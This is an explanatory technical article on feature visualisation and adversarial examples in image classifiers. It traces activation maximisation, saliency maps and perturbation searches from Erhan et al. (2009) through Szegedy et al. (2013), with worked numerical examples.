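# Feature visualisation and the discovery of adversarial examples in image classifiers

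## How an image is optimised against a fixed network

Feature visualisation is a way of studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks part of a trained network and has a computer search for the image that makes that part respond most strongly. This image is evidence of what the part detects. An adversarial example is an image, usually a photograph, that someone has altered so slightly that people still see the same object but the network labels it wrongly. A group at the Université de Montréal introduced the visualisation method in 2009. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) reported adversarial examples for deep networks.

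Feature visualisation, a tool for understanding networks, uses nearly the same computation as the search for adversarial examples, which is a way of breaking them. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) attribute the difference to the starting point. An unconstrained search from random pixels often ends in a pattern that nobody can recognise, while a search from a real photograph may easily end in an adversarial example.

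### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "airliner". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each value between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), with one value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers.

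The list passes through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each coordinate of a layer's output is called a unit, or neuron. A weighted combination of the units in a layer is called a direction. A feature is a property of the image that the network computes and uses, whether or not a person could name it.

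The last layer produces the class scores, or logits. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability.

A class's probability can rise even when its score does not. Suppose three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The first probability rises to 98% if the first score rises to 6, but also if the first score stays at 4 and the other two each fall by 2. A search that maximises a probability can therefore succeed by suppressing the other classes, without adding evidence for the chosen class to the image. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the score when they made pictures of what a network had learned about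 each class. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were less clear. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, also favours the score, and adds a rival explanation that softmax may be harder to optimise through.

### Changing the weights and changing the pixels

A new network has random weights, so the labels it assigns are worthless. Training adjusts the weights using a large set of labelled photographs; Simonyan and colleagues used 1.2 million, in 1,000 classes, from the ImageNet collection. For each photograph the computer calculates a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. The computer then uses a procedure called backpropagation to calculate how the loss would change with each weight, and shifts every weight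 a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

Input optimisation uses the same machinery on the other set of numbers. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write the two problems in matching form. With θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for a change to the image, they are:

- Training: minimise loss(θ, x, y) over θ.
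- Attack: maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, where δ must come from a set of small changes.

The weights stay fixed in the second problem. They also stay fixed in feature visualisation, which maximises the response of a chosen part of the network instead of the loss.

Write a(x) for whatever the search is to maximise, say one class score. The input gradient, ∇a(x), is the list of rates at which a changes as each pixel value changes while the weights stay fixed. It has one entry for every number in the image, and a single run of backpropagation delivers all of them. One step of gradient ascent is then

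x ← x + η∇a(x)

where η, the step size, is a small positive number. Pixels that would raise the score if they were brighter get brighter, those that would raise it if they were darker get darker, and the most influential pixels move furthest. The computer repeats the step until the response passes some threshold or a set number of steps runs out.

An image of two pixels shows the arithmetic. The score a(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ is high when the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark. It rises at a rate of 2 with the first pixel and falls at a rate of 1 with the second. Because the score is linear, its input gradient equals its weights, (2, −1), for every image. The search starts from a uniform grey, (0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0.5, and uses a step size of η = 0.1. The first step adds (0.2, −0.1), which gives the image (0.7, 0.4) and a score of 1.0. The second step gives (0.9, 0.3) and a score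 of 1.5. The third would raise the left pixel to 1.1, which is brighter than white, so the computer clips it to 1. After two more steps the search reaches (1, 0), where the score is at its maximum of 2.

The score of a deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from one image to the next. But as Simonyan and colleagues point out, the score near any given image is approximated by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient at that image. Each step of the search therefore works as it does with two pixels, and the computer then calculates a new gradient at the new image. Every start leads to the same corner in the two-pixel case, but in a deep network a search from a photograph of a dog and a search from noise follow different gradients and can end in very different images. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey, however, that searches from different samples of noise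 often end in similar images.

### What to maximise, where to start, what to penalise

Three choices define any search of this kind. The first is the quantity to maximise. *Feature Visualization* lists the main options for someone studying a network: a single unit, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image), a whole layer, a class score or a class probability. Someone who wants a misclassification can raise the loss on the correct label, in which case any wrong label will do, or raise the score of a chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner call the first kind of attack untargeted and the second targeted.

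The second choice is the starting image, which may be random noise, a photograph or a blank image. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros, which in their set-up represents the average of the training photographs.

The third choice is what to penalise or forbid during the search. In feature visualisation, the penalty or constraint usually applies to the image itself. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the sum of squared pixel values from the score, which discourages extreme pixels. Later researchers devised many other image priors, meaning penalties or constraints that keep the result close to the statistics of natural images. In an adversarial search, the penalty or constraint applies to the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label,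 while Mądry and colleagues fixed a maximum size in advance and searched within that limit.

| Starting image | Penalty or limit | Quantity maximised | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or a blank | On the image, for departing from natural statistics | A unit, a direction or a class score | Feature visualisation |
| A photograph | On the change from the photograph | A wrong class's score, or the loss on the right class | Adversarial example |
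| Noise or a blank | None | A class score or probability | An image that people cannot recognise |

The table is not exhaustive. The optimisation framework in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), for example, also covers inversion, the attempt to reconstruct an image from the network's response to it.

The first two rows are exactly related when the score is linear. If the score is w·x, where w is the list of weights, and we subtract λ times the sum of squared pixel values, the image that maximises the result is w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights. If we instead subtract λ times the sum of squared *changes* from a photograph x₀, the maximum is at x₀ + w/(2λ). The best perturbation is therefore the same image that the visualisation produced. With the weights (2, −1) and λ = 10, it is (0.1, −0.05) in both cases. (A negative pixel value makes sense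 if zero stands for the average image.) The equality does not hold for deep networks, because the gradient at a photograph differs from the gradient at a blank image, and only experiments can show how much of the resemblance remains.

Fleuret's lecture slides, *Optimizing inputs*, include short working code for both searches. The visualisation starts from faint noise and takes 250 steps to raise the "paper towel" score of a network called VGG16, with a penalty on fine detail. The adversarial search starts from a photograph of a Weimaraner, a breed of dog, and takes 15 steps to raise the loss of another network, AlexNet. The label changes to "Labrador retriever" after two steps, "brush kangaroo" after five and "sundial" after seven, where it stays. A photograph of a desktop computer keeps its label until the end of the run, when the label changes to "desk".

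Fleuret's adversarial code does not penalise changes to the image, which stays close to the original photograph only because the steps are few and small. In *Gradient Ascent*, a lecture on the same procedure, Athitsos also relies on small steps, and stops once the target class has a high enough probability. He paired 24 photographs with 11 wrong classes each and tried to make ResNet50V2 return the wrong class, succeeding in 239 of the 264 cases. With steps ten times as long he succeeded in 259, but the images looked noisier and less like the originals. The lecture then applies the same idea to hidden units, to find which patterns they respond to.

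### The size of a perturbation

Two measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single entry. The first step in the two-pixel example was (0.2, −0.1), so its L2 size is √(0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.22, and its L∞ size is 0.2.

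With so few pixels the measures nearly agree, but in a full-sized image they can differ greatly. If every pixel in a 224 by 224 greyscale image changes by 1/255, the perturbation has an L∞ size of 1/255, or about 0.004, and an L2 size of 224/255, or about 0.88. If instead a single pixel changes from black to white, both sizes are 1. The two perturbations are about equally large by the L2 measure, but the second is 255 times larger by the L∞ measure.

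An ordinary image file, with 8 bits per pixel, can record no difference smaller than 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if every pixel differs by less than this. Reported sizes depend on the scale of the pixel values. In their best-known example the L∞ size is 0.007, which corresponds to a single 8-bit step on the scale their network uses, not on a scale from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues divide the L2 size by the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives a typical change per value. Fleuret divides it by the L2 size of the photograph, and his two perturbations come to 1.02% and 0.27%.

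None of these numbers measures what people notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. Mądry and colleagues give the example of small rotations and shifts of the whole image, which norm limits do not capture.

Fleuret tested 1,000 random perturbations of the photograph, each twice as large as the adversarial one, and none changed the label. Size alone therefore does not explain the wrong labels either. The search finds a direction that random sampling would almost never hit.

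### Images that look unchanged and images that look like nothing

The third row of the table produces another sort of failure, the fooling image, which is easy to confuse with an adversarial example. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) named it and drew the distinction in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. An adversarial example is an altered photograph that a person cannot tell from the original, such as a picture of a lion that the network labels "library". A fooling image looks like static or an abstract pattern to a person, but the network labels it "lion" with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues made such images mostly by artificial evolution, which keeps random changes that raise the network's confidence, but plain gradient ascent from an average image with a little noise also worked.

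Adversarial examples and fooling images also lie in different parts of the space of all possible images. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class, and photographs occupy only a small part of each region. An adversarial example is very close to a photograph, just over the border of a neighbouring region. A fooling image can lie deep inside a region, far from any photograph. Fleuret uses height to explain why confidence can be so high there. Hardly any man is three metres tall, but a model that classifies people as men or women by height would give a higher probability of "man" at three metres than at two. Training rewards a network for telling classes apart, and an image can be extreme in the features that separate the classes without looking like a member of any of them.

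The term "adversarial examples" is not used uniformly. *Feature Visualization* applies it to the noisy patterns produced by an unconstrained search, although these neither start from a photograph nor look like one. The distinction matters because a network's failure on a fooling image may mean only that it was never trained on anything similar. That explanation is much less plausible for an adversarial example, since Szegedy and colleagues found theirs very close to ordinary images that the network had classified correctly.

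## Images synthesised to excite a chosen unit, 2009 to 2013

By 2009, researchers routinely made pictures of the first layer of an image network. A first-layer unit has one weight for every pixel, so researchers can display its weights as a small image, called a filter. In networks trained on photographs, filters often look like short edges. A third-layer unit's weights apply to the outputs of the second layer rather than to pixels, so they do not form a picture. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues wanted to make pictures for units at any depth.

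### Choosing images or making them

Researchers can find out what a unit responds to by running a large collection of images through the network and looking at the ones that excite it most. Neuroscientists had long worked like this. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat many images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle, as Nguyen and colleagues recount in their survey.

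Erhan and colleagues saw problems with this kind of dataset search. Someone has to decide how many images to keep for each unit and then work out what they have in common. Often only part of an image excites the unit, and the image alone does not show which part. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be detecting either the bird or the branch. The dataset may also lack the most informative image.

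Erhan and colleagues treated the pixels as free variables and looked for the image that most excited a chosen unit, rather than searching only existing images. They named this procedure activation maximisation.

Dataset search still has the advantage of finding varied images that excite the unit to different degrees, while a single optimisation gives one extreme case. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the optimisation had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detected fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

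### The 2009 experiments

For a unit with activation h(x), Erhan and colleagues posed the problem

x* = arg max h(x) subject to ||x|| = ρ

where ||x|| is the L2 size of the image and ρ is a fixed number. They measured the activation before the unit's non-linearity, as the sum of the unit's weighted inputs plus a constant.

Without the constraint on the image's norm, the problem has no solution even for a first-layer unit. The unit's activation is w·x plus a constant, so doubling the contrast of any image x with w·x > 0 increases it. With the norm fixed at ρ, the best image is ρw/||w||, which is the unit's filter rescaled. For first-layer units, activation maximisation therefore gives the same result as the older method of displaying the filter directly, and it also applies to higher layers.

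The two-pixel example from the previous section had weights (2, −1), and its search ended at (1, 0) because the computer clipped each pixel to the range from 0 to 1. With a fixed size of ρ = 1 instead, the answer is about (0.89, −0.45), which makes the second pixel darker than black. Erhan and colleagues allowed such values. They tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 for images of digits, but the results were worse, and they argued that a picture meant to resemble a filter need not be a valid image. The image that best excites a unit may therefore be one the network could never receive from a camera.

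The search started from an image whose pixels were random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The computer took a step along the input gradient, rescaled the pixel values so that the image's norm matched the average in the dataset, and repeated this until the activation had almost stopped rising. In the two-pixel example, a first step from (0.5, 0.5) would reach (0.7, 0.4), and rescaling would then change the image to (0.87, 0.50). The same step size worked for all the units in a layer.

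Erhan and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of network that learn from unlabelled images. The first, a deep belief net, is a stack of layers, trained one after another, that models the probability distribution of its training images and can generate new ones. The second is a stacked denoising autoencoder, in which each layer learns to restore a corrupted copy of its input. One training set contained 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, produced by distorting the standard MNIST collection, and the other contained 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

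The search produced complex, partly interpretable images for third-layer units, and some of those from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits. In the networks trained on natural image patches, it produced gratings for second-layer units of the deep belief net and corners for second- and third-layer units of the autoencoder.

Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starts per unit, and most runs reached roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This consistency was the main surprise, because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels and could have many separate peaks, in which case each search would climb the nearest one. The researchers concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or, for these data at least, each unit's response had one dominant peak.

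With slightly larger inputs, natural patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on a single image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that these patches were too varied for any simple picture to represent a higher-layer unit. They expected better results from convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors across the whole image.

For each unit they kept the run with the highest activation, which does not always give the clearest image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes using a model of brain activity to search for images that would excite a face-selective area of the cortex. Every run produced a face-like image, but the run with the clearest face did not have the highest activation.

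An image optimised for one unit might simply excite the whole layer, so Erhan and colleagues also fed each image to the network and recorded every unit's response, correcting for units that respond to almost anything. The images mostly excited the units they were made for.

A deep belief net can also generate images while one unit is kept switched on. These images looked like training examples, while those from activation maximisation looked more like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues suggested that the parts might describe a single unit more accurately, since many other units help to produce a complete digit. They admitted that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods.

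### What one optimal image leaves out

Even a perfectly reliable search returns only one image per unit, but a useful detector responds to many different images. The web page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, which accompanies a 2010 paper by Quoc Le and others, raises this problem and describes a way to address it. The computer finds the optimal image, then calculates the second derivatives of the activation there, which give the rate at which the response falls off in each direction. It then makes a short film of the image changing along the directions in which the response falls least.

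The optimal image for one unit was a striped patch. The films showed the patch shifting, rotating and changing size, all of which the unit evidently tolerated. The response fell fastest when the edges of the patch rotated in opposite directions, so the unit was sensitive to whether the edges were parallel.

Units with random weights served as a control. Some of them also had striped optimal images, so a neat optimal image is not enough to show that a unit has learned a meaningful feature. Their films, however, showed messy changes, while those of trained units showed a clean shift or rotation.

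### Faces and cats from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, applied activation maximisation to a far larger network. It had nine layers and 1 billion trainable parameters, when other large networks had around 10 million. The training set contained 10 million unlabelled frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. The network learned to reconstruct its input from a sparse set of responses. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

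Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of them faces, to see whether any unit had become a face detector. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face if the activation exceeded the threshold, and kept the best accuracy. The best unit reached 81.7%, compared with 64.8% for calling every image "not a face".

Picking the best of many units and thresholds on the test images inflates the result, but selection can explain only part of it. The best unit in the same network before training scored 67.0%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74.0%. When Le and colleagues used a separate face detector to remove frames with faces from the training set, the best unit's score fell to 72.5%, so much of the unit's selectivity came from the faces in the videos.

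Le and colleagues then checked whether the input that most excited the unit was a face. They looked at the 48 test images that excited it most and synthesised an image to maximise its response, with the image's L2 norm fixed at 1. Both methods produced faces. The synthetic image is the better evidence, because 35% of the test images were faces and even a mediocre detector could have filled the top 48 with them. Le and colleagues valued having both methods because a search of the test set may pick up noise and an optimisation may stop at a local maximum.

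They found and visualised a unit for cat faces and another for human bodies in the same way. On test sets with the same share of positive images, the cat unit reached about 75% accuracy and the body unit about 77%. Both were clearly above the 64.8% baseline, but the cat unit still misclassified about a quarter of the images at its best threshold. The images that most excited the body unit were all black and white because its test set contained no colour images, which shows how a collection of such images can mislead.

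### Pictures of a whole class

Le and colleagues trained their network without labels, so they needed labelled test images to find the unit that detected faces. Simonyan and colleagues avoided this problem in December 2013 by using a classifier, in which each output unit corresponds to a known class. Their network had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. The correct class was missing from its top five predictions for 17.7% of the validation photographs.

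For a class c with score S(I) on an image I, they solved

arg max S(I) − λ||I||²

starting from an image of zeros. They added the average training image to the result before displaying it.

The penalty replaces the fixed size that Erhan and colleagues used. For a linear score, both methods give the same image, w/(2λ), if the fixed size ρ equals ||w||/(2λ). But with the penalty, the size of the image varies with the strength of the unit's weights instead of being set in advance. Researchers still use such a penalty. *SALVE* (2025) includes it in a search that starts from noise and maximises features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into separate components.

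Each resulting picture combined several aspects of a class. Nguyen and colleagues note that such pictures may show scattered pieces of several bell peppers instead of one whole pepper. The classifier may have learned only local cues, such as shiny green skin. But the search method may also be the cause, because changing pixels one by one makes it easier to add another patch of skin than to form a coherent pepper.

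The gradient shows why Simonyan and colleagues preferred the score to the probability. If P is the probability of class c, and Pₖ and Sₖ are the probability and score of each class k, then

∇ log P = ∇S − Σ Pₖ∇Sₖ

The first term adds evidence for class c. The second removes evidence for every class in proportion to that class's current probability, including some of the evidence that class c shares with other classes.

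Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made to maximise the score for "hartebeest", an antelope, is likely to strongly excite the unit for "impala" too, because the two animals look alike. They favour maximising the probability, or its logarithm, when the aim is to find what is unique to one class. Maximising the score is better for finding everything that counts as evidence for the class, including features it shares with other classes.

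### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues also used the input gradient without any search. To make a saliency map, they calculated the gradient of one class score at a photograph and displayed the size of each entry as the brightness of a pixel. For a colour image, they used the largest absolute value among each pixel's three entries.

They expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which requires entrants to draw a box around the object. They used the colours of the brightest 5% of pixels to model the object and those of the dimmest 30% to model the background, then separated the two with a standard segmentation program. The resulting boxes had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on more than class labels, achieved 29.9%. The maps evidently carry information about where objects are, although the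 colour segmentation also contributed to the result.

Simonyan and colleagues explained their saliency maps by noting that the pixels with large gradients are those that need to be changed "the least to affect the class score the most". They meant this as a reason to look for the object there, but it also describes where a small perturbation has the greatest effect.

The linear approximation makes the connection exact. For a small perturbation δ of a photograph I₀,

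S(I₀ + δ) ≈ S(I₀) + w·δ

where w is the input gradient at I₀. Suppose a photograph has just four pixels and the gradient is (4, −1, 0.5, 0.1). The saliency map is then (4, 1, 0.5, 0.1). To lower the score by 0.2, an attacker could darken the first pixel by 0.05. Using only the last pixel would take a change of 2, which is twice the distance from black to white. The smallest perturbation by the L2 measure follows the gradient across all four pixels: it is about (−0.046, 0.012, −0.006, −0.001), with a size of 0.048. Most of the change falls on the brightest pixel of the map.

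A saliency map does not contain enough information to construct an attack. It discards the signs of the gradient, which determine whether to brighten or darken each pixel. It also covers only one class, while a wrong label requires another class's score to exceed the correct one's. The relevant gradient is therefore that of the difference between the two scores, in which the effects of pixels that raise both equally cancel out. The calculation also holds only for images close to the photograph, and does not show whether the label would change before the perturbation became visible. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient to make maps, and did not report altering a photograph in the gradient's direction.

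In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made visible changes to photographs. They slid a grey square across each one and recorded the network's output at every position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct label dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the label became "tennis ball". A person can understand this error, because the square hides the dog's face but not the ball.

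The main contribution of Zeiler and Fergus was another way of making pictures of hidden units. They criticised activation maximisation because it needs a carefully chosen starting image and does not show the range of inputs a unit accepts. The nine starts in the 2009 experiments weaken the first criticism for small images, but the failure on 20 by 20 patches supports it for larger ones. Zeiler and Fergus's alternative, the deconvolutional network, starts from a real photograph that excites a unit and runs the response backwards through the layers to show which structures in the photograph produced it. They did this for the nine strongest responses of each detector. In one case the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections picked out the grass in the background.

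Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvolutional network with the input gradient layer by layer and found that the two methods differ only in how they treat the step that replaces negative values with zero. Backpropagation, which computes the gradient, blocks the signal where the original input to that step was negative, while the deconvolutional network blocks it where the backward signal itself is negative.

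### Whether a strong response shows what a unit means

These studies assumed that an input that strongly excites a unit shows what the unit means, and they tested parts of that assumption. Erhan and colleagues showed that repeated searches on small images gave consistent results and that the patterns were mostly specific to their units. Le and colleagues compared a picture with the unit's behaviour on thousands of real images, but only for units selected because they detected faces, cats or bodies. Zeiler and Fergus found that a detector's activity fell when a grey square covered the structure their visualisation had picked out, which is direct evidence that the structure was exciting the detector.

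None of them measured whether people read the pictures correctly. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls the subjectivity of such readings a major limitation of visualisation, since they typically depend on the authors' own inspection. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, later tested people's readings by showing them images that strongly or weakly excited a detector, then asking which of two new photographs would excite it more. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic and 92% when they were photographs; guessing would give 50%. The synthetic images came from the more refined method of *Feature Visualization*, so the experiment does not show how informative the 2009 or 2013 pictures were. It does show that synthetic images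 can help people predict a detector's behaviour, and that photographs found by searching a dataset, the method Erhan and colleagues had hoped to improve on, can help them more.

The early studies also left open whether a unit's response to an extreme input is closely related to its response to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that the two can be completely unrelated. They modified a network by adding units that stayed inactive on natural images but became active when a search pushed the response beyond its natural range. The optimised pictures for all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, while the network's accuracy on photographs did not change. They also found that, in unmodified networks, optimised images and photographs of the same class activated largely different units in the intermediate layers. An optimised picture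 may therefore show what excites a unit most without reliably showing how the unit responds to photographs.

Before 2013, nobody checked whether single units were the right thing to visualise. Erhan and colleagues chose them by analogy with the study of individual neurons in the brain. In 2013, the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that reported adversarial examples also compared units with random directions.

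## The 2013 paper that reported adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues reported two findings, which they reached by different methods. To study what units respond to, they searched existing images, without synthesising any, for the ones that most excited single units and random directions. They found the adversarial examples by optimising pixels to make networks fail.

### Units and random directions

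φ(x) denotes the list of activations in one layer when the network receives the image x. The response of a direction v is the dot product φ(x)·v. If a layer of three units has the activations (3, 0, 1), the response of its first unit is 3, and the response of the direction (0.6, −0.64, 0.48) is 0.6 × 3 − 0.64 × 0 + 0.48 × 1 = 2.28.

Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions using images that the networks had not seen in training: MNIST test digits for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, and ImageNet validation photographs for AlexNet. They found the images that most strongly activated a unit and those that most strongly activated a random direction, then compared the two sets by eye. The digits for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The AlexNet photographs also seemed to share themes in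 both cases. The researchers concluded that a random direction was as meaningful as a unit, and that the meaning lay in the layer's activations as a whole.

The evidence for this was the researchers' own interpretation of short rows of images. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, slides for a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, objects that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. In one experiment, people shown random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". The slides raise the question of how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of random training images, a control that the paper lacks.

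Even if the themes were real, they would not show that units and random directions are equivalent. A trained layer tends to give similar images similar activations, so the images with the largest activations along almost any direction may resemble each other, whether or not the network uses that direction.

### Counting the concepts that units detect

Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection by eye with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts and objects. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so they show where a lamp appears in an image as well as whether there is one.

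For each unit, the computer found the activation level that the unit exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection, and marked the regions above that level. For each concept, it then divided the area where these regions overlapped the labelled regions by the total area the two covered. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds did not change how the networks ranked against each other.

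To test the 2013 claim, they took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places and applied a random rotation to its 256 units. The rotation replaces the units with 256 new directions at right angles to each other, each a mixture of the old units. It loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the number of concepts with a detector would have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced the number by less.

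In a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations, they also retrained the upper layers of one network, which reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. The alignment between units and human concepts is therefore real in these networks, but good classification does not depend on it.

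One of their examples suggests how the 2013 comparison could have missed the difference. The top images for a rotated direction that matched the concept "head" looked highly consistent, but over the whole collection that direction matched heads less well than the best single unit did. Someone who looked only at the top images would have judged the two equivalent.

The later result does not show that units are always the right thing to study. The method can match a unit only to concepts that people have named and labelled. The alignment also depends on how a network is trained. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the activations in each layer, sharply reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Both papers compared units with random directions, so a layer might still represent features along particular directions that are neither single units nor random,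 as the theory of superposition predicts.

### The search for the smallest perturbation

A good classifier gives the same label to photographs of an object from different viewpoints, although such photographs differ greatly pixel by pixel. Arguments for deep networks had concentrated on this difficult kind of generalisation. They took for granted that a network would also give the right label to an image almost identical to one it had already classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for the closest image with a different label:

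minimise ||r||₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is an image with m pixel values, r is the perturbation, f gives the classifier's label, and l is a wrong label chosen in advance. The second condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image.

The first condition is awkward for a computer, because a label either changes or stays the same and so gives no gradient to follow. The researchers therefore replaced it with a loss, which changes smoothly:

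minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is low when the network gives the wrong label a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. If c is too high, the search barely changes the image, and the network still labels it correctly. If c is too low, the search changes the image more than necessary.

An example with two classes shows how c controls the result. Suppose the correct class scores 2 higher than the other, and this lead shrinks by 4 for every unit of distance along the gradient. The border between the classes is then 0.5 units away. At a distance t, the lead is 2 − 4t and the loss on the wrong label is log(1 + e^(2 − 4t)), so the computer minimises ct + log(1 + e^(2 − 4t)). The best t depends on c as follows.

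| c | Distance moved | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | Unchanged |
| 2 | 0.50 | On the border |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | Changed |
| 1 | 0.77 | Changed |

The constant c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so the largest c that still changes the label gives the smallest successful perturbation. The paper specifies the *minimum* c, which appears to be a slip. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) applies the constant to the loss instead, so there the smallest successful value is correct.

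Tabacof and Valle also describe how to find the constant. They start with a tiny value and double it until the search produces the wrong label. They then repeatedly try the midpoint between the highest value that failed and the lowest that succeeded, until the gap is negligible. Each attempt starts from the previous perturbation to save time.

Each attempt is a complete optimisation over the pixels, and both groups used box-constrained L-BFGS to do it. Plain gradient ascent uses only the current gradient, while L-BFGS also uses the last few to estimate how the slope is changing, which usually lets it reach a solution in fewer steps. The box constraint keeps the pixels in range. Methods like L-BFGS are hard to use to optimise hundreds of millions of network weights, but the images Tabacof and Valle used had at most 146,523 pixel values.

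The penalty method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, meaning that it had a single valley. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the search may settle in a valley that is not the lowest. Smaller perturbations than those in the 2013 paper may therefore exist.

### Ostriches, cars and digits

Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet label photographs of various objects "ostrich". They chose the published examples at random. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508, a typical change of about 1.7 grey levels per pixel value on a 0–255 scale, although individual pixels may change by more. The paper shows the perturbations magnified ten times so that readers can see them.

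The method also worked on the billion-parameter network that Le and colleagues had trained on YouTube frames. The researchers added a simple classifier that used the network's last layer to decide whether an image showed a car, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier no longer recognised the cars. They found an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network they studied.

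The researchers took their most detailed measurements on six small classifiers for MNIST digits. Three were linear, with no hidden layers, and differed in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two had two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one network and 200 in the other. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder. For each classifier, the researchers measured the average distortion needed to reduce its accuracy on the training digits to 0%.

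It took a distortion of 0.058, or about 15 grey levels, to fool the network with 100 units per layer, which got 1.64% of the test digits wrong. The linear classifier with the weakest weight decay got 7.4% wrong and took a distortion of 0.062 to fool, so the network was more accurate but no harder to fool. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay took a distortion of 0.14, but it got 20% of the test digits wrong even without a perturbation. The similar figures for linear and deep classifiers also suggest that the cause is not specific to deep networks, a point that the later linear account builds on.

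The digits needed about nine times as much distortion as the AlexNet photographs, so the evidence that the perturbations are nearly invisible comes mainly from the photographs. In their own experiments, Tabacof and Valle also found that distortions were larger and easier to see in digits than in photographs.

Szegedy and colleagues had no MNIST results for convolutional networks but guessed that these networks would behave similarly. Gu and Rigazio (2014) reported such results in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Their convolutional network misclassified 0.9% of ordinary test digits and 100% of the adversarial ones. The average distortion was 0.095 on their measure, compared with 0.084 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

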